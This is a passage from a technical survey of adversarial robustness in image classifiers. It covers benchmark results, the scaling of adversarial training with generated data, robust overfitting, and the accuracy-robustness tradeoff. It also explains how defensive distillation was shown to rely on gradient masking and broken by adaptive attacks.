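| Swin-L with MeanSparse | 2024 | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

A WideResNet is a convolutional network. The first number in its name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width as a multiple of a basic version.

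The leaderboard does not include the strongest ImageNet result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a vision transformer with one billion parameters, trained on about a billion images. To keep the computation manageable, its developers used a light attack for most of the training and then fine-tuned the network intensively. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record.

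### Whether these figures are too high

A better attack could lower all of these numbers. Scionis and colleagues looked for one by combining minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools a network instead of searching within a fixed distance of the original image. They chose the combinations using 17 robust networks and then tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each.

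In $L_\infty$ they found almost nothing to correct. Their largest ensemble, which used 12,000 passes through the network per image, was weaker than AutoAttack at the standard budgets by 0.2 points on average. In $L_2$ the ensemble lowered robust accuracy below AutoAttack's result by 1.5 points on average. Most of that drop came from the ImageNet networks, which lost 2.9 points on average, while the CIFAR-10 networks lost 0.7. But none of those 13 networks was trained against $L_2$ changes. On the five CIFAR-10 networks that were, all of them among the first 17, the ensemble and AutoAttack agreed to within 0.1 points.

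The leaderboard's figures for plain adversarially trained networks therefore look close to the best that current gradient attacks can do. However, the study provides little evidence about gradient masking, because Scionis and colleagues used only white-box attacks that follow gradients. They acknowledge that such attacks do not faithfully test defenses that obscure their gradients.

MeanSparse, in the last row of the table, shows that AutoAttack can overstate robustness. It adds an operator to a trained network that flattens small variations of the network's internal features around their mean. Adding it to the 2024 WideResNet raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack, which replaces the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, lowered accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the figure without the operator. RobustBench records the same pattern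 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar images in 100 classes, and for another CIFAR-10 network, which went from 71.07% to 72.08% with the operator and then to 68.94% under the adaptive attack. The leaderboard ranks networks by their lowest accuracy under any known attack, so MeanSparse does not lead on CIFAR-10. The 62.12% on ImageNet is an AutoAttack figure for a network with the same operator, so it is probably a little too high.

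### What produced the gains

Moving from PGD training to TRADES changed the loss but not the architecture, and raised robust accuracy by about nine points. The largest single gain since then has come from more data. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) has two entries on RobustBench, both using a WideResNet-70-16. The model trained only on CIFAR-10's training images reached 57.1% robust accuracy, while the one trained with additional images from outside the dataset reached 65.9%. Clean accuracy was also almost six points higher with the additional images.

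Generated images later replaced the outside ones. They come from a diffusion model, a program that learns from real images how to turn random noise into new ones. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million of them to train networks of three sizes, which allows a fair comparison by size. The smallest, a PreActResNet-18, reached 58.5%, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.4% and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.1%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 70.7% with the largest network and half as many images, from a better generator.

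Other changes have helped less. Averaging the weights over training raised one network's leaderboard score from 61.6% to 62.5%. A redesign of the WideResNet gained 0.4 points over the 2023 result.

Wu and colleagues measured how much model size and training time help when data are plentiful. Their base-size transformer reached 71.3% after 2,000 epochs (passes through the data) and 72.5% after 6,000. A larger version reached 72.2% after 2,000 epochs. They needed both the larger version and 10,000 epochs to reach 74.97%.

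### Robust overfitting

Extra images help so much partly because adversarial training on a small dataset can go on too long. Accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls, even as accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, a problem called robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, which happens because the training attack is weak, it also occurs when the attack is strong. The network learns to withstand attacks on the particular images it has seen hundreds of times, and this robustness carries over less and less to new ones.

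The simplest remedy is to stop training early. According to Wu and colleagues, the 2023 recipe does this by setting aside 1,024 training images, attacking them with 40-step PGD after every epoch, and keeping the version of the network that did best. Another remedy is label smoothing, which trains the network to have slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.5% to 71.1%.

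Generated images address the cause of overfitting, because the network rarely sees the same one twice. Wu and colleagues trained their base transformer for 1,000 epochs without early stopping and varied the share of generated images. With real images only, its final accuracy was 77.2% on clean images and 56.9% under 40-step PGD. With 90% generated images, it was 94.4% and 73.8%. With generated images only, accuracy under attack was 73.6%. The experiment does not show whether the network trained on real images did worse because it overfit or because it had too little data, and transformers need more data than convolutional networks do. But with generated images, robustness was still improving at 6,000 epochs. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as it usually does on CIFAR-10, and four in five of them are generated, the network had by then seen each of the 50 million generated images only about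 five times.

### Where the gains level off

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained the 73.71% network, estimated how far this approach can go. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the resulting test losses:

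$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{c}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{g}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. FID measures how far the generated images, as a group, are from real ones, and is zero for a perfect generator. The other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects the third, and a loss of $E$ remains even with a perfect generator.

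That remainder puts the accuracy ceiling near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. Their best network took a little over $10^{21}$, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of about a billion and its exact figures are not very reliable. It also assumes the same training method and type of network, and Wu and colleagues have since done better with another type. It is safer to conclude that simply scaling up the 2024 recipe is not a practical way to close the gap.

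The formula is more useful for allocating a given amount of computation efficiently. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to match the previous record with 20% less training computation. They also beat that record by about a point with a network a third of the size.

They also questioned whether 100% is the right target. In a small study, they showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that roughly 10% of all attacked test images no longer fit their original label. For example, people no longer recognized one image of a horse as a horse. Such images are by definition not adversarial examples, but the benchmark still counts them as failures. If the estimate is right, they make up more than a third of the 26% of images that the best network gets wrong under attack, and human accuracy on the benchmark is only about 90%.

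### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but seldom compare it with that of an ordinary network. Bunzel's VanillaBench makes this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained networks in four RobustBench rankings. It subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinary ("vanilla") network from that of each robust network. It uses several ordinary networks for this, including the most accurate one ever published and one with the same architecture as the robust network.

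| Ranking | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The last column is the better measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the gap to the best ordinary network also reflects better architectures and far more training data. VanillaBench has a filter meant to exclude networks that used additional data, but its best ImageNet network is CoCa, at 91.0%, with or without the filter. CoCa's developers trained it on billions of outside images, so the filter evidently does not work well.

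For about half of the networks in the same-architecture column, nobody has published the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with exactly the same architecture, so Bunzel used a similar one. Using only exact matches changes the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points and the others by half a point or less. A more serious problem is that many of the robust CIFAR networks trained on millions of generated images and the ordinary ones did not. Those images might make an ordinary network more accurate too, in which case the true loss of accuracy is larger than the table suggests.

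The averages also include many old networks. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.6% among those published in 2019 to 77.4% among those published in 2024. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.7% accuracy on clean images, about six points below the best ordinary network.

### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Bunzel credits Tsipras and colleagues' *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) with the theoretical argument that robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. Suppose, for example, that an image has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the correct label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but averages +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other.

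A classifier that adds up the weak features gets a total that averages 300 in the direction of the correct class, with a standard deviation of 100, so it is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class, the weak features look exactly as they would for that class, and the classifier is right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1. In this example, the robust classifier is about five points less accurate on clean inputs, and more data or computation would not close the gap.

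Nobody has shown that photographs are like this, and several results suggest that much of the measured drop in accuracy has other causes, such as too little training data. An earlier analysis models each class as a cloud of points around its own center. In this model, a single labeled example can be enough for good clean accuracy, but robustness requires a number that grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues build on this analysis to prove that unlabeled examples can make up the difference.

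The experiments with generated images fit that account. In the 2019 TRADES experiments, clean accuracy fell by almost ten points as the weight $\beta$ on stability rose from 0.1 to 5. Wu and colleagues varied $\beta$ over a narrower range with 50 million generated images. Lowering it from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 93.1% to 95.2% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.7% to 71.2%, so clean accuracy and robustness did not conflict, at least over that range.

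The training method may also reduce accuracy unnecessarily by using full-strength attacks on images near the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues selected the training images that a network classifies correctly but that an attack can get misclassified with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. When they trained with much weaker attacks on those images, clean accuracy improved and robustness hardly changed. Weakening the attacks on all the other images reduced robustness considerably.

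Another explanation is that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from how robustness is defined. Standard robust training trains the network to give the same answer everywhere in the ball, even where the true label becomes less certain. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* proposes comparing the network's output at each altered image with the correct label probabilities for that image. A perfect classifier would then also be perfectly robust. This removes the conflict in theory but had little effect in practice. The paper's WideResNet-70-16, trained with a million generated images, has a clean accuracy of 89.0% and a robust accuracy of 63.4% on RobustBench. A 2021 entry with the same architecture and number of generated images has 88.5% and 64.2%.

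### Beyond the training budget

Everything so far concerns attacks within the budget the network trained on. The simplest way to leave that set is to keep the same norm and allow larger changes. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify image $x$, and is zero if the network is wrong to begin with, robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \text{share of test images with } d(x) > \varepsilon.$$

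Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0$ and cannot rise as $\varepsilon$ grows. The min-max objective pushes $d(x)$, the distance from $x$ to the nearest adversarial example, above the training budget but does not reward making it much larger.

The linear cat classifier from earlier shows what happens when an attacker exceeds the training budget. Each extra 1/255 of budget lets the attacker lower the classifier's score by another 0.12. A cat image with a clean score of 1.1 is still classified correctly at the full training budget of 8/255, with a margin of 0.14, and at 9/255, but not at 10/255. How steeply accuracy falls past the training budget depends on how many images have such small margins. For the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy fell sharply.

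Some networks lose accuracy under attack faster than others as the perturbation budget grows. Scionis and colleagues found two ImageNet networks that swap ranks at $L_\infty$ budgets above 4/255, so the one ranked higher on the leaderboard is less robust to a slightly stronger attacker. On CIFAR-10 with $L_2$ perturbations, 17 of 20 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied.

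Training with a larger budget would shift the decline to larger attack budgets, but it would probably lower clean accuracy further. In the worked example above, the weak features are safe to use only if the budget stays below 0.03, and a larger budget makes more features unusable. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, however it is trained.

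Changing the norm can lower accuracy more than raising the budget a little. The CIFAR-10 network that Scionis and colleagues found most robust in $L_\infty$ over the whole range of budgets kept 66.5% accuracy at 8/255. When they attacked it in $L_1$, which limits the *sum* of all the changes, with a budget of 12, its accuracy fell to 7.8%. Changing every value by 8/255 adds up to about 96, so the $L_1$ attacker could make only an eighth of the total change that the network was trained to withstand, but could concentrate it on a few pixels. On ImageNet, one network kept 39.1% accuracy in $L_\infty$ at 4/255 but only 1.6% in $L_2$ at a budget of 3.

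These are worst-case results, so they do not show how a network handles any particular large change. An attacker who can choose any pixel pattern in a ball large enough to contain the brightened frog photograph will fool most networks. But the photograph is only one point in that ball, and a network may well classify it correctly.

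## Defensive distillation, and why it does not make a network robust

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, mainly because the trainer has to attack the network at every step. Defensive distillation requires no attacks, only a second round of ordinary training. It leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, and in its first tests it cut the success rate of a standard attack from above 95% to below 1%. But the attack failed in those tests because it could no longer get usable gradients. The adversarial examples still existed, about as close to the original images as before.

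### Ordinary distillation

Distillation began as a way to make networks smaller. A large network, or the average of several, is often more accurate than a small one but takes more computation to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The usual training label is "hard", meaning that it names one class and gives no information about the others. The large network's output is a "soft" label, which gives a probability for every class and so contains information about how likely each mistake is. For example, a photograph of a BMW has only a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

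The difficulty is that a good network is nearly certain of its answers, so the interesting probabilities are minute. For one handwritten 2, the network might rate "3" at one in a million and "7" at one in a billion, and for another 2 the reverse. Differences that small have almost no effect on the training loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

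$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and a higher one flattens the probabilities. For example, logits of 10, 4 and 0 become probabilities of 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005 at $T=1$, but 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09 at $T=5$. As $T$ grows, the probabilities approach the same value, though their order never changes. The small network trains on the flattened labels, using the same high temperature in its own softmax, and then runs at $T=1$.

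Distillation works well on the MNIST digits. On the 10,000 test images, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained only on hard labels, but 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at $T=20$. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected one parameter, the network's bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the large network's soft labels for images of other digits.

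### The defensive version

The idea of using this procedure against attackers comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They had no interest in a smaller network, so they gave both networks the same architecture:

1. Train a first network on the hard labels, with its softmax at a high temperature $T$, such as 20 or 100.
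2. Run it on the training images, still at temperature $T$, and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, also at temperature $T$.
4. Put the second network to use with its temperature set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues gave two arguments for expecting robustness, one of which concerns overconfidence. Hard labels push a network toward a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, even on an ambiguous image. For a handwritten 7 that resembles a 1, the first network might give probabilities of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". A second network trained on such probabilities should fit individual images less tightly, and its output should change more gradually between them.

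The other argument concerns sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when a pixel changes. Differentiating the softmax at temperature $T$ gives

$$\nabla_x p_i=\frac{p_i}{T}\Big(\nabla_x z_i-\sum_l p_l\,\nabla_x z_l\Big).$$

The factor $1/T$ shrinks every entry, so a high temperature makes the output less sensitive to each pixel. The deployed network runs at $T=1$, which removes this effect. Papernot and colleagues argued that the lower sensitivity nevertheless stays in the weights, which do not change with the temperature. They described this argument as an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

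Both arguments have a gap. The formula shows lower sensitivity only for fixed logits, but training determines the logits and can make them larger to compensate for the division. The soft-label argument has a different problem. Papernot and colleagues noted that a perfectly trained second network would give exactly the same probabilities as the first, so the second round of training would achieve nothing. They relied on real training being imperfect, and on their experiments.

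### The results that made it popular

Papernot and colleagues tested nine-layer convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 against the saliency map attack, which some of the same researchers had developed earlier. The attack estimates how much each input value affects each class, sets the most useful values to an extreme, and repeats until the network predicts the target class or the attack has changed 112 values. The researchers used 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network assign each image to each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network.

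| Temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At $T=100$ the attack reached its target in about 4 of 900 attempts on MNIST and 46 of 900 on CIFAR-10. Distillation changed clean accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added a test with FGSM on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time against an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time against one distilled at $T=100$.

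Papernot and colleagues also reported that distillation reduced the gradients an attacker would use by factors of up to $10^{30}$. They took this as evidence of a smoother network. On MNIST, they found that the average share of input values the attack had to change rose from 1.55% to 14.08%.

These measurements already suggested another explanation. For 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average gradient of the network distilled at $T=100$ was below $10^{-40}$, compared with only 8 images on the ordinary network. The experiments used single precision, a 32-bit number format that loses accuracy below about $10^{-38}$ and cannot store anything smaller than about $10^{-45}$. Most of these gradients were therefore too small to represent accurately, if at all. The 14.08% is also close to the attack's limit of 112 pixels, or 14.3% of an MNIST image, so it probably reflects where the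 attack stopped more than how much of the image it would have had to change to succeed.

The confidence figures do not fit the first argument either. On CIFAR-10, Papernot and colleagues found that the network's average confidence over the test set, counting wrong answers as zero, rose from 71.85% at $T=1$ to 81.06% at $T=20$. The $T=20$ network was right on 81.39% of the images, so after the return to $T=1$ its confidence in its correct answers must have averaged over 99%, even though soft labels were supposed to discourage overconfidence. Papernot and colleagues saw the higher confidence as an improvement. Even if an attacker knew about the defense, they wrote, "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack".

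### A worked example

A network with two classes, cat and dog, is enough to show what goes wrong. Let $g = z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dog}}$ be the gap between the logits. The softmax then reduces to

$$p_{\text{cat}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}.$$

Suppose the soft label for a photograph of a cat is 0.99. To match it, a network needs a logit gap of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ at $T=1$ and $100 \ln 99 \approx 460$ at $T=100$. Training at the high temperature therefore makes the gap 100 times larger, which exactly cancels the division by 100.

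Then the defender sets the temperature back to 1 and leaves the logits as they are. The probability of "dog" is now about $e^{-460}$, or roughly $10^{-200}$. Single precision cannot hold a number that small, so the computer stores the probability of "dog" as 0 and the probability of "cat" as exactly 1. For an image of a cat, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at $T=1$ is

$$\nabla_x L = -\,p_{\text{dog}}\,\nabla_x g,$$

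which is now zero for every pixel. FGSM takes the sign of zero and changes nothing, and PGD has no direction to follow.

An attacker who knows about the distillation can divide the logits by 100 before computing the gradient. The probability of "dog" is then 0.01 again, and the gradient is $-0.0001\,\nabla_x g$. This is small but not zero, which is enough for FGSM and PGD because they use only the signs of the gradient's components. The attacker can then run the resulting image through the unmodified network. The temperature doesn't affect the network's label, which is "cat" when $g$ is positive and "dog" when $g$ is negative.

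Larger logits do not move the decision boundary either. Suppose an ordinary network's gap falls from 4.6 to 0 when an attacker changes every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction. If distillation only makes the logits 100 times larger, the same change takes the gap from 460 to 0. The distilled network's output is flat around the image but drops sharply at the boundary, where it is 100 times more sensitive than the ordinary network's, so the distilled network is no smoother.

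### The first break

Real distilled networks are not exact scaled copies of ordinary ones, so the size of their logits has to be measured. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, rebuilt the MNIST defense at $T=100$, the setting that had been hardest to attack. They summed the absolute values of the ten logits for each image, and the average sum was 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one, about 83 times larger.

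They then repaired the saliency map attack. The main change was to divide the logits by $T$ before the softmax and take the gradient of the result. They also simplified how the attack scores pixels, so that it could pick one pixel at a time instead of a pair. The repaired attack reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average, about 36. The original attack had succeeded 0.45% of the time on a network of the same design.

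The repaired attack succeeded only 86% of the time against an ordinary network and had to change about 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner concluded only that the distilled network was no more secure than the ordinary one. They warned against inferring that distillation made the network slightly easier to fool, because they had tuned the attack on distilled networks.

Vanishing gradients do not explain every failure of the saliency map attack. Papernot and colleagues used a version that takes gradients of the softmax output, which round to zero. The version they had originally published takes gradients of the logits, which do not vanish, but it also fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner attribute this failure to the attack treating all logits as equally important. If the logits run from −100 to 10, raising the lowest to −90 does not change the network's answer, but lowering the highest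 to 0 may. Yet the attack rejects a pixel that helps the target class if the pixel does more to help classes that have no chance of being chosen. Carlini and Wagner argue that larger logits make this fault worse. That explanation seems incomplete, since multiplying every logit by the same number would not change which pixels the attack picks. The distilled network's logits must also differ from the ordinary network's in some other way.

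### Attacks on the logits, and transfer

Dividing by $T$ repairs an attack on one particular defense. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that do not depend on the temperature at all. To turn an image $x$ into target class $t$, their $L_2$ attack looks for the change $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

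The first term keeps the change small. The second is the amount by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the target's, and it reaches zero when the network is about to classify the input as $t$. A binary search finds a value of $c$ just large enough for the attack to succeed. $\kappa$ is normally 0, and a larger value makes the attack continue until the target's logit is $\kappa$ above the others. Neither term uses the softmax, so the probabilities can round to zero without affecting the attack.

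Carlini and Wagner also built $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ attacks that use the same loss. All three attacks produced adversarial examples for every image tested, on both distilled and ordinary networks. The table gives the average size of the change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
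|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner's claim that distillation added almost no value is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation nearly doubled the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances. The distilled CIFAR-10 network was still not usefully robust. Its $L_\infty$ distance of 0.023 is about 6/255, which is less than the usual budget of 8/255, and an attacker who will accept any wrong answer needs a smaller change than one who wants a particular answer.

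Temperature also had almost no effect on the new $L_2$ attack. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The old attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as the original paper had reported. With the new attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05.

They also broke the defense without using the distilled network's gradients, by attacking an ordinary network and feeding the resulting images to the distilled one. Images that only just fool the first network often fail to fool the second, so they raised $\kappa$ to make the first network misclassify the images by a wide margin. Between two ordinary networks, nearly all such images transferred once $\kappa$ reached about 20. Every image transferred to a distilled network once $\kappa$ reached 40. An attacker can therefore defeat the defense without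 knowing the distilled network's weights or temperature, and without using semantic perturbations.

Dividing the logits by $T$ makes most of the older attacks work again on distilled networks, but FGSM still fails. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why, since FGSM should work in the two-class example. Its failure does not show that distillation makes a network robust, because FGSM takes only a single step and is a weak attack. Even on an ordinary MNIST network, it reached a randomly chosen target only 42% of the time, while the iterative $L_\infty$ attack succeeded on every image.

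### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is a standard example of gradient masking because it removes the gradients that attacks use but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, credit the definition of gradient masking to a 2017 paper by Papernot, who also helped invent defensive distillation, and others.

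Masking can also occur without a defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to tell whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that the networks became extremely confident. For one marked bubble, a network produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of "not marked" should have been about $3\times10^{-43}$, but both it and the gradient were computed as zero. For a similar-looking bubble with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the smaller probability was about $10^{-16}$ and the gradient was nonzero.

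Mahmood and colleagues ran an automated version of PGD against a ResNet-20 and let it change every pixel by the full range from black to white. The network's accuracy stayed at 100% when the attack used the cross-entropy loss, but fell to 0% when it used a loss computed from the difference between the two logits. No classifier could be as robust as the first result suggests, because an attacker with that budget can replace a marked bubble with a blank one. The second loss is Croce and Hein's without its denominator, which Mahmood and colleagues had to drop because it needs at least three classes.

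Athalye and colleagues list signs that should make a tester suspect masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

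The ballot classifiers showed the third and fifth signs. Distilled networks show the second, because adversarial images made for another network fool them while the standard white-box attacks fail. None of these signs is conclusive, and a network can mask its gradients without showing any of them.

Detecting masking is still an open problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds no single procedure that covers deterministic networks, randomized networks and newer kinds of system. It also cites work in which Li and colleagues attribute overestimated robustness in TRADES to masking caused by certain training settings. Adversarial training therefore does not guarantee that a network is free of masking, as the collapse of FGSM training had already shown.

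### Adaptive attacks and the 2018 case study

The remedy is to test a defense with an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one constructed after the defense is completely specified and restricted only by the threat model. Dividing the logits by $T$ is about the simplest example. The 2015 evaluation of defensive distillation instead used an existing attack that had worked on ordinary networks, and the attack's failure was taken as evidence of robustness.

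Researchers repeated this mistake in other defenses for years. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations whose designers claimed white-box robustness without mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, under the threat models the designers had chosen.

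The attacks dealt with three causes of masking. One is a step in the defense that has no usable gradient. "Thermometer encoding", for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally to get its answer, but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The defenders had reported 50% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.031, and 80% when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. The new attack reduced these figures to 0% and 30%.

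Other defenses alter the input at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. An attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many draws. One such defense resized each ImageNet photograph by a random amount and added a random border. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that a stronger attack, covering more of the random choices, was computationally impossible. An attack that averaged the gradient over many draws reduced accuracy to 0%.

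A third group of defenses runs a long computation to clean up the image before classifying it, and the gradient vanishes or explodes as it passes back through the many steps. PixelDefend, which moves an image toward more typical ones, had a reported accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9% by using an approximate gradient. Defense-GAN, the one defense they broke only partly, also cleans up the image. Their attack on it succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST.

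The two defenses that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for the method of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, close to what its designers had reported. AutoAttack's lower figure of 44.0% is a small correction compared with the fall from 80% to 30%. The other method, which trains partly on adversarial examples from an earlier network, kept 15% accuracy at half that budget. Its designers had claimed only 16%, because they had tested it with a strong attack.

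Thermometer encoding shows that gradient masking can also undermine adversarial training. Adding the encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from about 47% to 30%. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network did not learn to withstand a stronger one.

### The defenders' reply

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted the criticism. They wrote that the original method destroys the gradients that some attacks need but does not reduce the network's errors, and that examples transferred from an undefended network can evade it. Their new version still trains one network on information from another, but it replaces the high temperature with $T=1$ for both networks throughout.

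What passes from the first network to the second is now a measure of uncertainty. The first network processes each training image 20 times, each time with a different random set of its units switched off. If the logits vary a lot between these runs, the network is unsure about the image. Let $u$ be this variation, scaled so that the most uncertain training image has $u=1$. The second network has an additional "outlier" class, and its training labels are

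$$p_{\text{correct}} = 1-\alpha u, \qquad p_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha u,$$

with zero for all other classes. Papernot and McDaniel set $\alpha$ to 0.9, so an image with $u=0.1$ gets 0.91 for its correct digit and 0.09 for "outlier". The hope is that altered images, which lie away from the training data, will end up in the outlier class. An extra term in the loss is meant to handle very small changes. The network counts as successful on an adversarial example if it gives either the correct digit or "outlier".

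On MNIST, clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.3%, and the network rejected fewer than 1% of unaltered digits. Without the defense, the three attacks caused errors on 91–96% of images. With it, the network correctly handled a large share of the FGSM-type and saliency map examples when the $L_2$ change was below 4. An average change of 2.2 had been enough to fool the original distilled network, so this would be a considerable improvement if it held up against stronger attacks. The third attack, modeled on Carlini and Wagner's, still succeeded at certain settings of $\kappa$. Transferred examples worked about as well as direct attacks, which suggests that the new version masks its gradients less than the original did.

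Papernot and McDaniel tested the defense only on MNIST, with one small network, and called their evaluation preliminary. They aimed the targeted attacks at real digits rather than the outlier class, but otherwise they used existing attacks with various settings and did not design one around the way the defense measures uncertainty. Adversarial examples need not make the network uncertain, and an attacker who knows the defense can search for ones that the network accepts with confidence.

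Surveys still list the original method among the available defenses, usually with a warning. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions its "critical weaknesses". *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it insufficient on its own and recommends combining it with adversarial training or with a detector of adversarial inputs. Such a combination would get nearly all of its robustness from the other component, so the recommendation overstates the value of distillation. Distillation is more useful when adversarial training has already made the first network robust, because the student can then copy that robustness.

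## Copying robustness from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarial distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher, while the student is under attack. The teacher has already gone through adversarial training, whereas defensive distillation starts from an ordinary network, which has no robustness to pass on. The student is usually smaller than the teacher so that it can run on a phone or in a car, and small networks gain less from adversarial training than large ones. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial training as the real source of the robustness and distillation as a way to transfer it. That is broadly right, but much of the student's robustness comes from its own training on attacked images.

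### Matching the teacher on clean images

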